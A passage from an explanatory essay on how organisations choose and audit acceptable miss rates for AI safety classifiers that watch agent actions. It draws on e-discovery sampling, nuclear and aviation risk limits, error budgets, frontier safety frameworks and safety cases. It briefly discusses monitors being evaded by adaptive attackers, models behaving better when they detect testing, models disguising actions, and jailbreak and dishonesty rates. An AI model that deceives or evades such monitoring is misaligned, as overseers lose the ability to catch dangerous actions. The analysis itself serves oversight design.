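Catch rates, by contrast, fall when every stage has to flag an action before the system blocks it. The first stage of auto mode's classifier caught 93.4% of the overeager actions, and the second stage upheld about 89% of those blocks, so the two stages together blocked 83%. Grossman and Cormack (2020) warn lawyers about the same effect in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*. If a keyword search, a classifier and a human reader each find 70% of the relevant documents that reach them, together they find only 34%.

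### Sampling what the check let through

Lawyers can also look for misses in real material instead of test cases. In a lawsuit, each side has to hand over the relevant documents it holds, and lawyers often use software to select which of several million documents they will read. To find out what the software missed, they read a random sample of the documents it excluded. This is called an elusion test, and the share of the sample that is relevant is the "elusion" rate. An AI company can do the same with a random sample of the actions its check allowed.

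Reviewing the blocked actions is no substitute. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labels from the flagged items alone cannot put any useful limit on the misses. If a company examines every blocked action and no allowed ones, its evidence will be the same whether all the allowed actions were harmless or all were dangerous, so it cannot rule out either. A test with planted cases avoids this problem only by assuming that the planted cases resemble the real ones.

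An elusion test works best when its target is fairly common. Grossman and Cormack suggest reading 1,600 excluded documents. If none is relevant, they conclude with 95% confidence that no more than 0.23% of the excluded documents are. (The rule of three would give 0.19%. Their figure is higher because their calculator uses a two-sided interval.) For the hypothetical company, 0.23% of almost a million allowed actions is about 2,300 a day, which is 23 times the number of dangerous actions its agents attempt. Even if the company had no check, a sample of 1,600 actions would contain no dangerous ones 85% of the time. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, had already warned that small samples of this kind can give a misleading impression of perfect recall.

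To show that fewer than 20 dangerous actions per million get through, the company would have to read about 150,000 allowed actions and find no dangerous ones. It could spread the work over a month at 5,000 a day, but it would probably still fail, because at a true rate of 11 per million it should expect to find one or two. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any audit, however clever, must examine on the order of *N*/*m* items to certify fewer than *m* misses among *N* excluded items without making assumptions about where the misses are.

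A company willing to make such assumptions can use its reviewers' time more efficiently by having them first read the actions that the classifier's first stage flags and its second stage clears. In auto mode, the second stage clears most of what the first stage flags. At the March rates, the hypothetical company's classifier would flag and then clear about 81,000 harmless actions a day, along with about 10 of the 17 dangerous actions it misses. About one in 8,000 of the cleared actions would be dangerous, compared with one in 140,000 of the actions that the first stage let through. Reviewers would therefore find most of the misses much sooner, but this would not put an upper limit on the number of remaining misses.

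A low elusion rate can also mean a large number of misses when many documents are excluded. The law firm Sidley describes a lawsuit in US federal court in which one party found two relevant documents in a sample of almost 2,400, an elusion rate of 0.08%. The special master, whom the court had appointed to oversee the exchange of documents, applied that rate to the 660,000 excluded documents, estimated that about 530 relevant ones had been missed, and held that the parties needed to consider more searches. That estimate is rough because the sample contained only two relevant documents, and its 95% interval runs from about 70 to 2,000.

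The elusion rate alone also doesn't show whether a check works well. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a search that finds none of the relevant documents in a collection where 1% are relevant. Its elusion rate is 1%, which sounds excellent. To get a miss rate, the auditor has to compare the dangerous actions the check allowed with those it blocked, and judge both by the same standard.

The people who label the sample also need to be able to recognise dangerous actions. If they spot only half, the true number of misses is about twice what they report. Reviewers like Anthropic's paid testers would therefore be useless as auditors. The company must also finalise the check before looking at the sample. If it then uses the misses to improve the classifier, as it should, it needs a fresh sample to measure the improved version.

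### Events too rare to count

All these methods need observed failures, or enough failure-free trials to show that failures are improbable. For the worst outcomes, an organisation may have neither. Aviation regulators ask for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even this rate leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, engineers testing a single copy would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would wait an average of 114 years.

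A clean record alone is weak evidence that a system will keep running without failure. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who knows only that a system has run for some period without failing should give it a 50:50 chance of running for the same period again. A year without a catastrophe therefore gives even odds of another such year, and a one-in-eleven chance of ten more. Most people would expect better odds, but they would be relying on other evidence, such as the system's design, and that evidence would need its own justification.

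The record also has to come from the system now in use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, so an engineer cannot simply count failure-free operation before the repair as evidence about the repaired program. Anthropic changed its classifier between March and August, and the model that the classifier supervises changes too.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument and thought it still held. They said they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt with such tests is about the test itself, for example whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. An AI developer can generate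 millions of synthetic attacks overnight, but faces the same doubt.

The formula also fails against adversaries, because they choose the actions. If a classifier misses 1% of a varied set of attacks, an attacker who finds one of those missed attacks and keeps using it will succeed nearly every time. The base rate also rises as more people learn of the attack. The attacks in Anthropic's prompt-injection test had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those tested. The perfect score therefore shows that attacks built for one model did not work on its successors. It is much weaker evidence of how those models would do against an attacker who keeps adjusting an attack to the model in use.

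Littlewood and Strigini's methods assume that test cases are statistically representative of real use. If a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better, the base rate from the test will be too low, and running more trials will not correct it. Anthropic tuned its classifier to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both, and it says that it does not currently see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. The 17% miss rate is therefore weak evidence of how often the classifier would miss an action that a model was trying to disguise. Copies of one model could also fail at the same time, so an average of 11 misses a day might mean years with almost none and then thousands in an afternoon.

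Where counting does not work, researchers have begun to combine estimates of smaller parts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that its developers have applied to nine models of cyber risk. The modellers choose a representative scenario, such as a criminal group using AI to attack small firms with ransomware, and break it into steps. They estimate how often each step would succeed without AI, use test results to help estimate how much AI changes that, and combine the estimates into an overall figure. Where data are missing, they may ask experts for probabilities (expert elicitation).

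Unlike a single guess, this lets a critic dispute one step without rejecting the rest, and new evidence about a step can go straight into the model. But the uncertainty grows quickly with the number of steps. If a scenario has five steps and the experts could be wrong by a factor of three on each, the product could be wrong by a factor of more than 200 if all the errors run in the same direction, and by about 12 if they are independent. Experts who share the same assumptions are likely to err in the same direction. Ziosi and colleagues think the limits of expert elicitation for frontier AI are underexplored, and warn that numerical scores can seem more precise than they are. For loss of control over an AI system, there is no relevant historical record to check the experts against.

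Littlewood and Strigini argue that engineers should state a failure rate together with their confidence in it, so that weak evidence shows up as low confidence instead of being hidden by a list of good practices. Some safety engineers conclude instead that people should not put probabilities on design faults, because the numbers tempt them into self-delusion. If the evidence cannot support the rate that a system needs, Littlewood and Strigini see three honest options: keep the system out of use, deploy it while admitting that confidence in it is limited, or set a less demanding requirement. They regard the last as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which more testing cannot settle.

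## Deciding how much error to accept

The hypothetical company now knows that its classifier lets about 11 dangerous actions through each day. To judge that rate, it needs an acceptance criterion, preferably one chosen before the results came in, because a manager who has already seen the figure 11 can easily set the limit at 15 so that the classifier passes.

### Four kinds of criterion

The company could set an absolute limit, such as 20 uncaught errors a day. Britain's nuclear industry, for example, treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable, according to Ziosi and colleagues. An absolute limit doesn't change with how bad the old check was or how careless competitors become.

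An organisation can base the limit on its risk-bearing capacity, which is risk managers' term for the loss it could absorb without endangering its future. Suppose the company could afford one million-dollar error a year. Its agents attempt one such error a day, so its check could miss at most one in 365, or 0.27%. The better of the two checks in the earlier costing example missed 2% of these errors and would let through about seven a year, so the company would have to reject both.

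People can get around an absolute limit by choosing a convenient unit. If agents go from one million actions a day to two million, a limit of 20 errors per million actions allows 40 errors a day, while a daily limit of 20 still allows only 20. People can also set the limit so high that no likely result would exceed it.

Alternatively, the company could require the new check to be no worse than the old one. European transport regulation has a similar principle, known by its French initials GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), under which a new system may add no more risk than the existing state of the art. With this rule, nobody has to agree on how much harm is acceptable, and an error in the estimated base rate doesn't affect the comparison. The most common way to abuse the rule is to choose a weak baseline, such as a reviewer who approves almost everything.

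The baseline can also drift. Suppose each new check may miss up to 5% more errors than the one before, a difference that a small test could not detect. After ten such changes, uncaught errors could have risen by 63%. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises although no single comparison looks alarming. An organisation can guard against this by comparing each new check with the original as well as the latest one.

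Safety regulators often ask for risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Some risks are intolerable whatever the benefit, and some are low enough to ignore. In between, an organisation has to keep reducing the risk, even after it has met its limit, until the next improvement would cost far too much for what it achieves. In British practice, an organisation may refuse an improvement only if the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

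Suppose the company's classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions. The company considers hiring people to review the roughly 81,000 actions a day that the first stage flags and the second stage clears, which include about 10 of the 17 misses. At 50 cents a review, this would cost about $40,500 a day. The average dangerous action cost about $11,000 in the earlier costing example, so reviewers who caught half of the 10 would prevent about $55,000 in losses a day, and the company should hire them. Reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's paid testers would prevent only about $15,000. The cost would then be 2.7 times the benefit, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is grossly disproportionate.

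That room for disagreement allows abuse, because the organisation usually does the calculation itself and can decide that whatever it already does is all that is practicable. A company can also abuse the principle by arguing that an existing safeguard may be removed because it costs more than it is worth, although the principle exists to justify adding safeguards. British safety specialists call this "reverse ALARP".

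Plain cost-benefit analysis has no such bias towards safety. Sampling would save the customer-service firm 9,500 readings a month and let through 171 more bad replies. If a reading costs $1, sampling pays as long as a bad reply costs less than about $56. The method makes the reason for the cut explicit and lets the firm compare several plans, such as reading one draft in five. But the firm saves the $9,500 while its customers bear much of the harm, so a firm that counts only its own losses will cut too far. Ziosi and colleagues add that the method is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high, and that it doesn't account well for harms to the public or harms that nobody can price.

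### A nuclear limit on added risk

Organisations in other fields have used a stated numerical limit to decide whether to relax safeguards, and the closest precedent comes from American nuclear power. A plant's operator may want to change a condition of its licence, perhaps to keep a backup system out of service for longer during maintenance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains how it judges such requests in its guide *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*.

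The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year in which a reactor's fuel overheats and is damaged. The NRC will normally consider a request that increases this frequency by less than one in a million per reactor per year, which it regards as very small. If the increase is between one in a million and one in 100,000, it will consider the request only if the plant's total stays below about one in 10,000. It does not normally consider larger increases. The limits are ten times stricter for accidents that would release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby could take shelter or leave.

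Because nobody could check these limits by counting accidents, the operator calculates the change in risk with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the failure rates of pumps, valves and people into an estimate for the whole plant. The NRC expects the model to match the plant as built and run, and wants the data and methods to be open to public review. If the calculated increase is too large, the NRC does not approve the proposed change. After approval, the operator monitors how the plant performs and corrects problems, but exceeding the forecast does not automatically restore the old requirement.

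An operator that meets the number must also describe the benefits of the change and show that they are in proportion to the added risk. It must preserve several layers of protection ("defence in depth"), partly because the risk model leaves out failures that nobody has thought of. The NRC prefers those layers to be equipment, and asks an operator that relies on procedures instead to show that it does not rely on them too heavily.

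An operator may bundle several changes into one request, so that a change that reduces risk offsets one that increases it. But the NRC does not let operators accept more risk from fairly likely events, such as a burst steam generator tube, in return for less risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. Otherwise, an operator could offset a risk that its staff will probably face with an improvement that is unlikely to be needed.

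The NRC has proposed new licensing rules, and its advisory committee's review covered "determinate and data-backed thresholds" for reactor safety assessments.

### Halving the distance between aircraft

Aviation authorities used to require a vertical distance of 2,000 feet between aircraft above 29,000 feet, where thin air makes altimeters less accurate. Starting over the North Atlantic in 1997, they relaxed this safety margin to 1,000 feet for heights up to 41,000 feet, which made room for six more flight levels.

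The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, set a target level of safety for the change. Loss of vertical separation should cause no more than five fatal accidents per billion flight hours. At most half of that may come from technical faults in how aircraft hold their height, which leaves the rest for mistakes by pilots and controllers. (The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, mentioned earlier, applies to the aircraft's own systems.)

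Collisions at this rate are too rare to count, so regional monitoring agencies track smaller errors instead. They use ground stations and portable GPS equipment to measure how closely aircraft keep to their assigned heights, and they collect reports of large deviations. They then enter both into a mathematical model of collision risk.

An operator whose aircraft strays too far has to fix it or lose permission to use the airspace. When a whole region exceeds the target, though, the authorities look for the cause and try to remove it, but they do not automatically go back to 2,000 feet. Several regions have reported estimates above the target, mostly because of human errors such as failed handovers between control centres, and kept the smaller separation while they worked on the problem.

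### Error budgets in software

Software reliability teams use error budgets, which Google popularised. The people responsible for an online service agree on what share of requests should succeed. If they choose 99.9% and the service receives a million requests in four weeks, they have a budget of 1,000 failures. While some of the budget remains, developers can release new features as fast as they like, even though new releases cause many of the failures.

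Monitoring software counts failures as they happen. Under a template policy that Google published, a team whose service has more failures in four weeks than its error budget allows stops all releases except security fixes and urgent repairs until the service is back within its target. The team knows this rule in advance, so nobody has to argue about whether to slow down while customers are waiting for a feature.

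Companies set these budgets themselves, without a regulator, and can change them. Yet breaching one triggers a consequence more automatically than in either of the regulated industries, probably because a release freeze is much less disruptive than shutting a reactor or removing half the flight levels over an ocean.

### What carries over to AI

An AI company could copy the NRC's practice by limiting both the increase in uncaught errors and the total. If the hypothetical company limited only the total, to 20 a day, it could replace careful reviewers with its classifier even though uncaught errors would rise from 5 a day to 11. A limit on only the increase would allow any number of small cuts to oversight, one after another.

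An AI company could also usefully split its limit, as ICAO splits its target, with one share for the classifier's misjudgements and another for people who switch the classifier off or exempt commands from it. Monitoring smaller errors is harder to copy. A company could count how often users reversed a dangerous action before it did any harm, but nobody has a tested model that converts such near misses into a rate of serious accidents.

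The release freeze applies most directly to AI oversight. A company could decide that if audits find more than a set number of misses in a month, it will stop widening the agents' permissions until the rate falls. This works for errors the company can tolerate while it learns. A failed web request does little lasting harm, and the user can try again. An error budget of one leaked customer database a year would be absurd, because the company cannot undo the leak by freezing releases.

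The biggest difference is in the data. Engineers have long failure records for pumps and altimeters, and next year's pump will be much like this year's. An AI developer may replace its model within months, and the new model may make different kinds of errors. To meet the NRC's standard, the developer would have to redo its measurements after every such change. A server also records its failed requests, but a dangerous action that the classifier allowed is logged like any other allowed action. Unlike an altimeter, the classifier may also face opponents who search for the conditions in which it fails.

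### Why AI developers use capability thresholds

Developers of frontier models mostly use a different kind of limit, the capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which the developer promises to add safeguards or stop. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, many of them published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing the most severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a group that evaluates AI models, covers twelve such policies and lists capability thresholds first among their shared elements. One of OpenAI's thresholds is reached when a model can produce a generation's worth of improvement in AI in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep doing so for several months.

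A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, while a risk limit is based on how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Developers have good practical reasons to prefer capability thresholds. They can test a model's knowledge of virology before they release it, but the chance that someone will use it to make a weapon also depends on who wants to, what materials and other tools they can get, and how closely the authorities are watching. There is no record of past incidents from which to estimate that chance, and waiting for one would be reckless if the first incident could kill thousands of people.

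The nuclear limits also rest on a proxy, since the NRC counts core damage rather than the deaths the public cares about. The NRC uses core damage because it can relate the frequency of such damage to its public health goals. A capability has no frequency, and Ziosi and colleagues write that capability thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect outside factors such as the threat landscape. This makes it harder for developers to justify and calibrate their safeguards.

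A capability threshold specifies when a developer needs a check, but not how good the check has to be. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, want developers to pair each capability threshold with a measurable threshold for safeguards. Their example is that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) should succeed. They also want the developer to explain why the two thresholds together keep the risk below a stated tolerance. An accepted miss rate would serve as the safeguard threshold for a check.

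### How the frameworks score on risk tolerance

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks as they stood in late 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention a practice, and 100% means it meets the highest standard. The table shows the scores for defining a risk tolerance and for risk analysis and evaluation, the category that includes it.

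| Developer | Defining a risk tolerance | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 16% | 28% |
| xAI | 13% | 21% |
| Anthropic | below 10% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | below 10% | 21% |
| G42 | below 10% | 18% |
| Amazon | below 10% | 16% |
| Magic | below 10% | 14% |
| Microsoft | below 10% | 13% |
| NVIDIA | below 10% | 11% |
| Naver | below 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | below 10% | 5% |

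The three leaders score best on describing the outcomes they want to avoid. Meta lists these outcomes for each type of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI gave a figure for misuse of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but no equivalent for loss of control over a model.

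None of the twelve states what probability of the harm would be acceptable. OpenAI's definition counts thousands of deaths as severe, but a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of them or only a one-in-a-million chance. The developers also score almost nothing for explaining how they chose a tolerance or for asking outsiders what it should be.

These scores rate published documents, so a developer with strict but unpublished limits would do badly. Stelling and colleagues assess whether a commitment exists, not whether it is a good one, so a developer with a precise but reckless limit could do well. They acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement and that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they scored. Assessments of wider safety practice also rank the companies differently. The Future of Life Institute's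 *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic the highest overall grade, and moves Meta up from sixth place to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh.

### xAI's numerical limits

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, came closest to publishing an accepted error rate, and has since removed it. In August 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) kept both that December. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" queries, which came from a set of biology and chemistry questions that xAI had developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. It also had to be dishonest less than half of the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when someone asks it neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. xAI said that it planned to add more thresholds.

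Stelling and colleagues report that no developer sets a measurable threshold for its safeguards. xAI's 1-in-20 limit looks like an exception, though a vague one. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI did not say whether the limit applied only to ordinary requests or also to jailbreaks. This matters because someone who wants a forbidden answer can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts would give slightly better than even odds of getting an answer.

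The version of the same post on the forum LessWrong calls the limits "near-meaningless" and describes how xAI applied them. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, it did not say whether the model had met the 1-in-20 limit. It wrote that the MASK results raised no serious concerns because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. This explanation suggests the model had missed the limit. The framework contained no exception for programming models, whereas Google's template for error budgets lists its exceptions in advance.

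The current version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June and contains neither number. xAI now says it will release a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, after considering risk tiers, safety margins and "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". It does not publish the tiers or the size of the margins, or explain in the framework why it dropped the two limits.

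Six weeks later, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reported that the new model scored below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous knowledge. The model answered 67.4% of the questions correctly on a test of practical virology, up from 65.5% for its predecessor. The published framework gives no threshold for this test, so readers cannot tell how far below it the model scored.

xAI does publish many measured error rates in the card. Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous request in two sets of biology and chemistry queries. It complied with 0.04% of standard jailbreaks, 1.0% of longer ones and 3.9% of those in a public test called StrongREJECT, where its predecessor had complied with 1.5%. Its dishonesty rate was 1.9% on a version of MASK with more lenient grading, which does not count obvious role-play as lying. These tests differ from the ones behind the old limits, so the comparison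 is loose, but xAI seems to have dropped two limits that its newest model could probably have met. With the 1-in-20 limit still in place, the rise from 1.5% to 3.9% would have looked like a model approaching its limit. Without it, readers have to decide for themselves whether 3.9% is too high.

### Should developers state a number?

Stelling and colleagues argue that every developer already has a tolerance, because it decides how much protection is enough each time it releases a model. If the developer writes that tolerance down, others can challenge it, its staff know what their safeguards have to achieve, and people can see when the developer lowers its standards. xAI's limits were poor, but because they were published, anyone who compares the versions can see that xAI removed them.

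The opposing argument is that nobody can yet support such a number for the worst risks. Google DeepMind has declined to attach acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misaligned models because it regards those thresholds as exploratory. xAI says in its current framework that the probability of particular loss-of-control scenarios is difficult to predict. Stelling and colleagues' own results partly support this argument. A developer that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. These results suggest that developers could borrow good governance from other industries today, but that the methods for analysing these risks may not exist yet.

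A limit that is too loose can also do harm. Under xAI's limit on MASK, a model that lied 49% of the time under pressure would have passed, and a customer who read only that xAI had a numerical criterion for honesty might have felt reassured. Some developers also worry that if a competitor goes ahead with weaker safeguards, a developer that keeps to a fixed limit will lose business and the world may be no safer. In the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards in that situation, while acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to act. Stelling and colleagues warn that if every developer measures itself against the others, one developer lowering its standard can lead the rest to lower theirs.

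The two sides are partly talking about different errors. The scientific objection is strong for a catastrophe that has never happened, but weak for the routine mistakes of a coding agent or a customer-service model, where a few hundred test cases and a measured base rate are enough for a usable estimate. A developer can say what share of dangerous shell commands it will allow its classifier to miss, even if it cannot put a probability on an engineered pandemic.

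Even for catastrophes, a developer can set a tolerance without knowing how large the risk is. It could say that it will accept at most a one-in-100,000 chance per year of causing 1,000 deaths, and admit that it cannot show whether its models meet that standard. The tolerance's effect then depends on who has the burden of proof. If critics have to show that the developer exceeds the limit, the limit will never stop a release, because they have no better data than the developer does. If the developer has to show that it stays within the limit, as a nuclear operator does, it may be unable to release the model at all. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid a stated tolerance even if they think the number is reasonable.

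A developer could start with the parts of the risk it can measure. It could publish a limit for each check's miss rate on a named test, say whether the test includes determined attackers, and commit to a response if a model fails. For the remaining risk, it could give a range and its confidence in that range. This would be more than any of the twelve frameworks contained, though not a full risk tolerance.

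### Adding up accepted risks

An organisation can also accept many small risks that are each reasonable but add up to a total nobody would have approved. Suppose the hypothetical company has ten teams, each running agents that perform a million actions a day, and it allows each team 20 uncaught errors a day. The company has then accepted 200 a day. If its managers want no more than 20 in total, each team can have only 2.

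Smaller shares are harder to verify. To show that its error rate is below 2 per million, a single team would have to check about 1.5 million allowed actions and find no dangerous ones, compared with 150,000 for a limit of 20 per million. The company could avoid most of this work by checking only the total, using one random sample of 1.5 million actions from across all ten teams, but it might then miss a single team with a high error rate.

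Small risks of disaster also add up. If an organisation separately accepts 30 independent risks, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, it has a 26% chance of at least one disaster that year. If all 30 depend on the same classifier, the disasters may instead happen together. A year with any disaster is then less likely, but an organisation that could survive one disaster might not survive 30 at once.

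The NRC tracks the combined effect of successive changes at a plant. A company that reduces its checks on AI could do the same by keeping a running total, with one entry for each check it has replaced, sampled or removed. The entries will not always be in the same unit. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI risks range from financial loss and physical injury to discrimination and the erosion of trust, and that researchers have hardly examined whether the usual methods of adding risks together work for such a mixture. They also leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable. Some industries let a reduction in one risk offset an increase in another. Under that principle, a developer could offset more leaks of private data with better protection against cyberattacks, even if the people whose data leaked were not the people who were better protected.

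Developers' frameworks mostly deal with one risk at a time. In its current framework, xAI promises to judge whether a model's "overall systemic risk" is acceptable, but does not explain how it combines the individual risks. No single company controls the total risk across the industry. If twelve developers each accepted a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the public would face a chance of about 1.2% a year. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for the whole industry. AI developers each set their own acceptable level of risk.

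## Recording and signing the acceptance in a safety case

The hypothetical company has set a limit of 20 uncaught dangerous actions a day and expects its classifier to miss about 11. Someone now has to decide that 11 is acceptable and sign a record of the decision that others can check later. Industries with long experience of dangerous machinery record such decisions in or alongside a safety case.

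### How a safety case is built

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is the main claim, for example that a risk is below a certain level. The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones and explains why the main claim follows from them. The evidence supports the smaller claims, and the scope states the conditions and assumptions under which the argument holds. Readers should treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them that it is safe.

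The company's main claim might be that fewer than 20 dangerous actions a day will get through once the classifier replaces staff approval. It needs to support this with four smaller claims: the agents take a million actions a day, one in 10,000 is dangerous, the classifier misses 11% of those, and every action reaches the classifier. The evidence would be activity logs, a sorted sample of blocked actions, test results and a check of the agents' settings. The company must also assume that its test commands resemble the dangerous actions its agents attempt, and that nobody changes the model behind the agents.

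Without the argument, a reader can't tell whether good evidence is enough to support the claim. The 11% miss rate, for example, does not by itself show that the daily total stays below 20. Feakins and colleagues found this gap in a published template for AI safety cases, which supports the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack with evidence but no argument.

In this structure, the acceptance criterion (20 a day) belongs in the main claim, and the residual risk (11 a day) belongs in the argument's conclusion. Acceptance is a separate decision and needs its own signed page that refers to the argument.

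Buhl and colleagues sketch a frontier AI safety case with a number in its main claim. They define unacceptable risk as an annual chance of at least one in ten million of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The sketch relies on the model lacking certain dangerous capabilities, so a developer using the sketch would still have to explain why the risk from a model without them is below that threshold. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and don't claim that such a case would be sound.

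### Matching the signature to the risk

Under MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, engineers rate each hazard for severity and probability. The most severe category, "catastrophic", includes a death or a loss of at least $10 million. A table converts the two ratings into a low, medium, serious or high risk, and defence acquisition rules specify who may accept each level. A programme manager can accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go to an executive responsible for several programmes, and high risks to the top acquisition official of the Army, Navy or other branch. A representative of the system's users must also formally agree to serious and high risks. The acceptance and any required agreement must come before the system exposes anyone to the hazard.

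A senior official may know less about the hazard than the programme manager, but can delay the programme or pay for a better safeguard. A manager with a fixed budget and a deadline may have no realistic choice but to accept the risk.

In the earlier costing example, the company's agents attempt one error a day that would cost a million dollars. If the classifier misses 11% of these errors, one gets through about every nine days. On the military scale, a million-dollar loss is "critical", one step below catastrophic, and a loss every nine days would surely be "frequent", so the risk is high. The manager of the agent team, who wants the agents to work faster, would not have the authority to accept it.

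Under the table, a catastrophic hazard that engineers rate as "improbable" is only a medium risk, so a programme manager can accept it. Whoever estimates the probability therefore helps to decide who signs. A company could guard against this by choosing the signatory based on the upper end of the estimate, or on severity alone when it has little data on probability. The standard has a similar safeguard for software. If a team skips the required analysis and testing of the most safety-critical software, it must record that software's contribution to the risk as high.

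ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires manufacturers to judge all the residual risks together as well as individually. The manufacturer sets its criteria for acceptable risk, including criteria for harms whose probability nobody can estimate. It then reduces each risk, evaluates what is left, and weighs the combined remaining risk against the device's benefits. For example, a hospital monitor might have a dozen alarms that each go off needlessly once a day. One such alarm is tolerable, but with a dozen, nurses might start to ignore the monitor. If the overall risk is too high, the manufacturer can add safeguards, change the device or narrow its intended use. If it is acceptable, the manufacturer must tell users about the significant risks that remain.

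An overall evaluation would also show the combined effect of the ten teams each accepting 20 uncaught errors a day. Each team leader could reasonably sign for 20, but someone senior to all ten would have to sign for the total of 200 a day.

### What frontier AI safety cases lack

Feakins and colleagues compared safety cases for frontier AI with those in older industries and found that AI researchers had borrowed the name and the basic idea but left out much of the method. The AI versions mostly justify a finished model: the developer tests it, finds no unacceptable behaviour and concludes that it is safe to release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the tests before release are only one part of the argument. For the company, this would mean starting the safety case while it is still deciding which approvals to drop, so that the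 analysis can change the plan.

In older industries, they write, the developer documents everything it did about each residual risk, and the risk owner then decides whether to accept that risk. In their example, an AI developer trains a model on human preferences so that it refuses to help with weapons, and adds a further safeguard because the training is imperfect. This kind of training can also make a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. The risk owner may decide to accept that side effect.

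Feakins and colleagues consider this step "implicit" in what frontier developers already do when they publish safety documents or release a model. A release implies that somebody accepted the remaining risk, but outsiders may not be able to tell who accepted it, which risks that person considered or whether more work was an option. Feakins and colleagues recommend hazard logs, in which an organisation lists its hazards and tracks what it is doing about each. They point out that frontier AI has no established industry standards from which a developer could derive its safety requirements. They also think regulators and users should help decide how much residual risk to tolerate.

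### What OpenAI requires

On 28 September 2026, six months after that criticism, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases covering the training of frontier models. It now thinks a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the internal challenges that a safety case faces under OpenAI's guidelines. Once the case is complete, someone other than its author writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and independently assessing the risk. The training team has to respond. A group of senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then reviews the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the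 run is directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI takes this into account in performance reviews. If anyone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI is to begin pausing all the affected runs. In September, OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers a model's path from research to use by staff and then to public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes how the safeguards change between these stages. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model. Once staff use the model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, so OpenAI depends more on classifiers and the model's own good behaviour.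 Before a model moves to the next stage, it and its safeguards must pass a safety review. An internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. If the evidence falls short of OpenAI's standard, the company may stop training or hold back a release.

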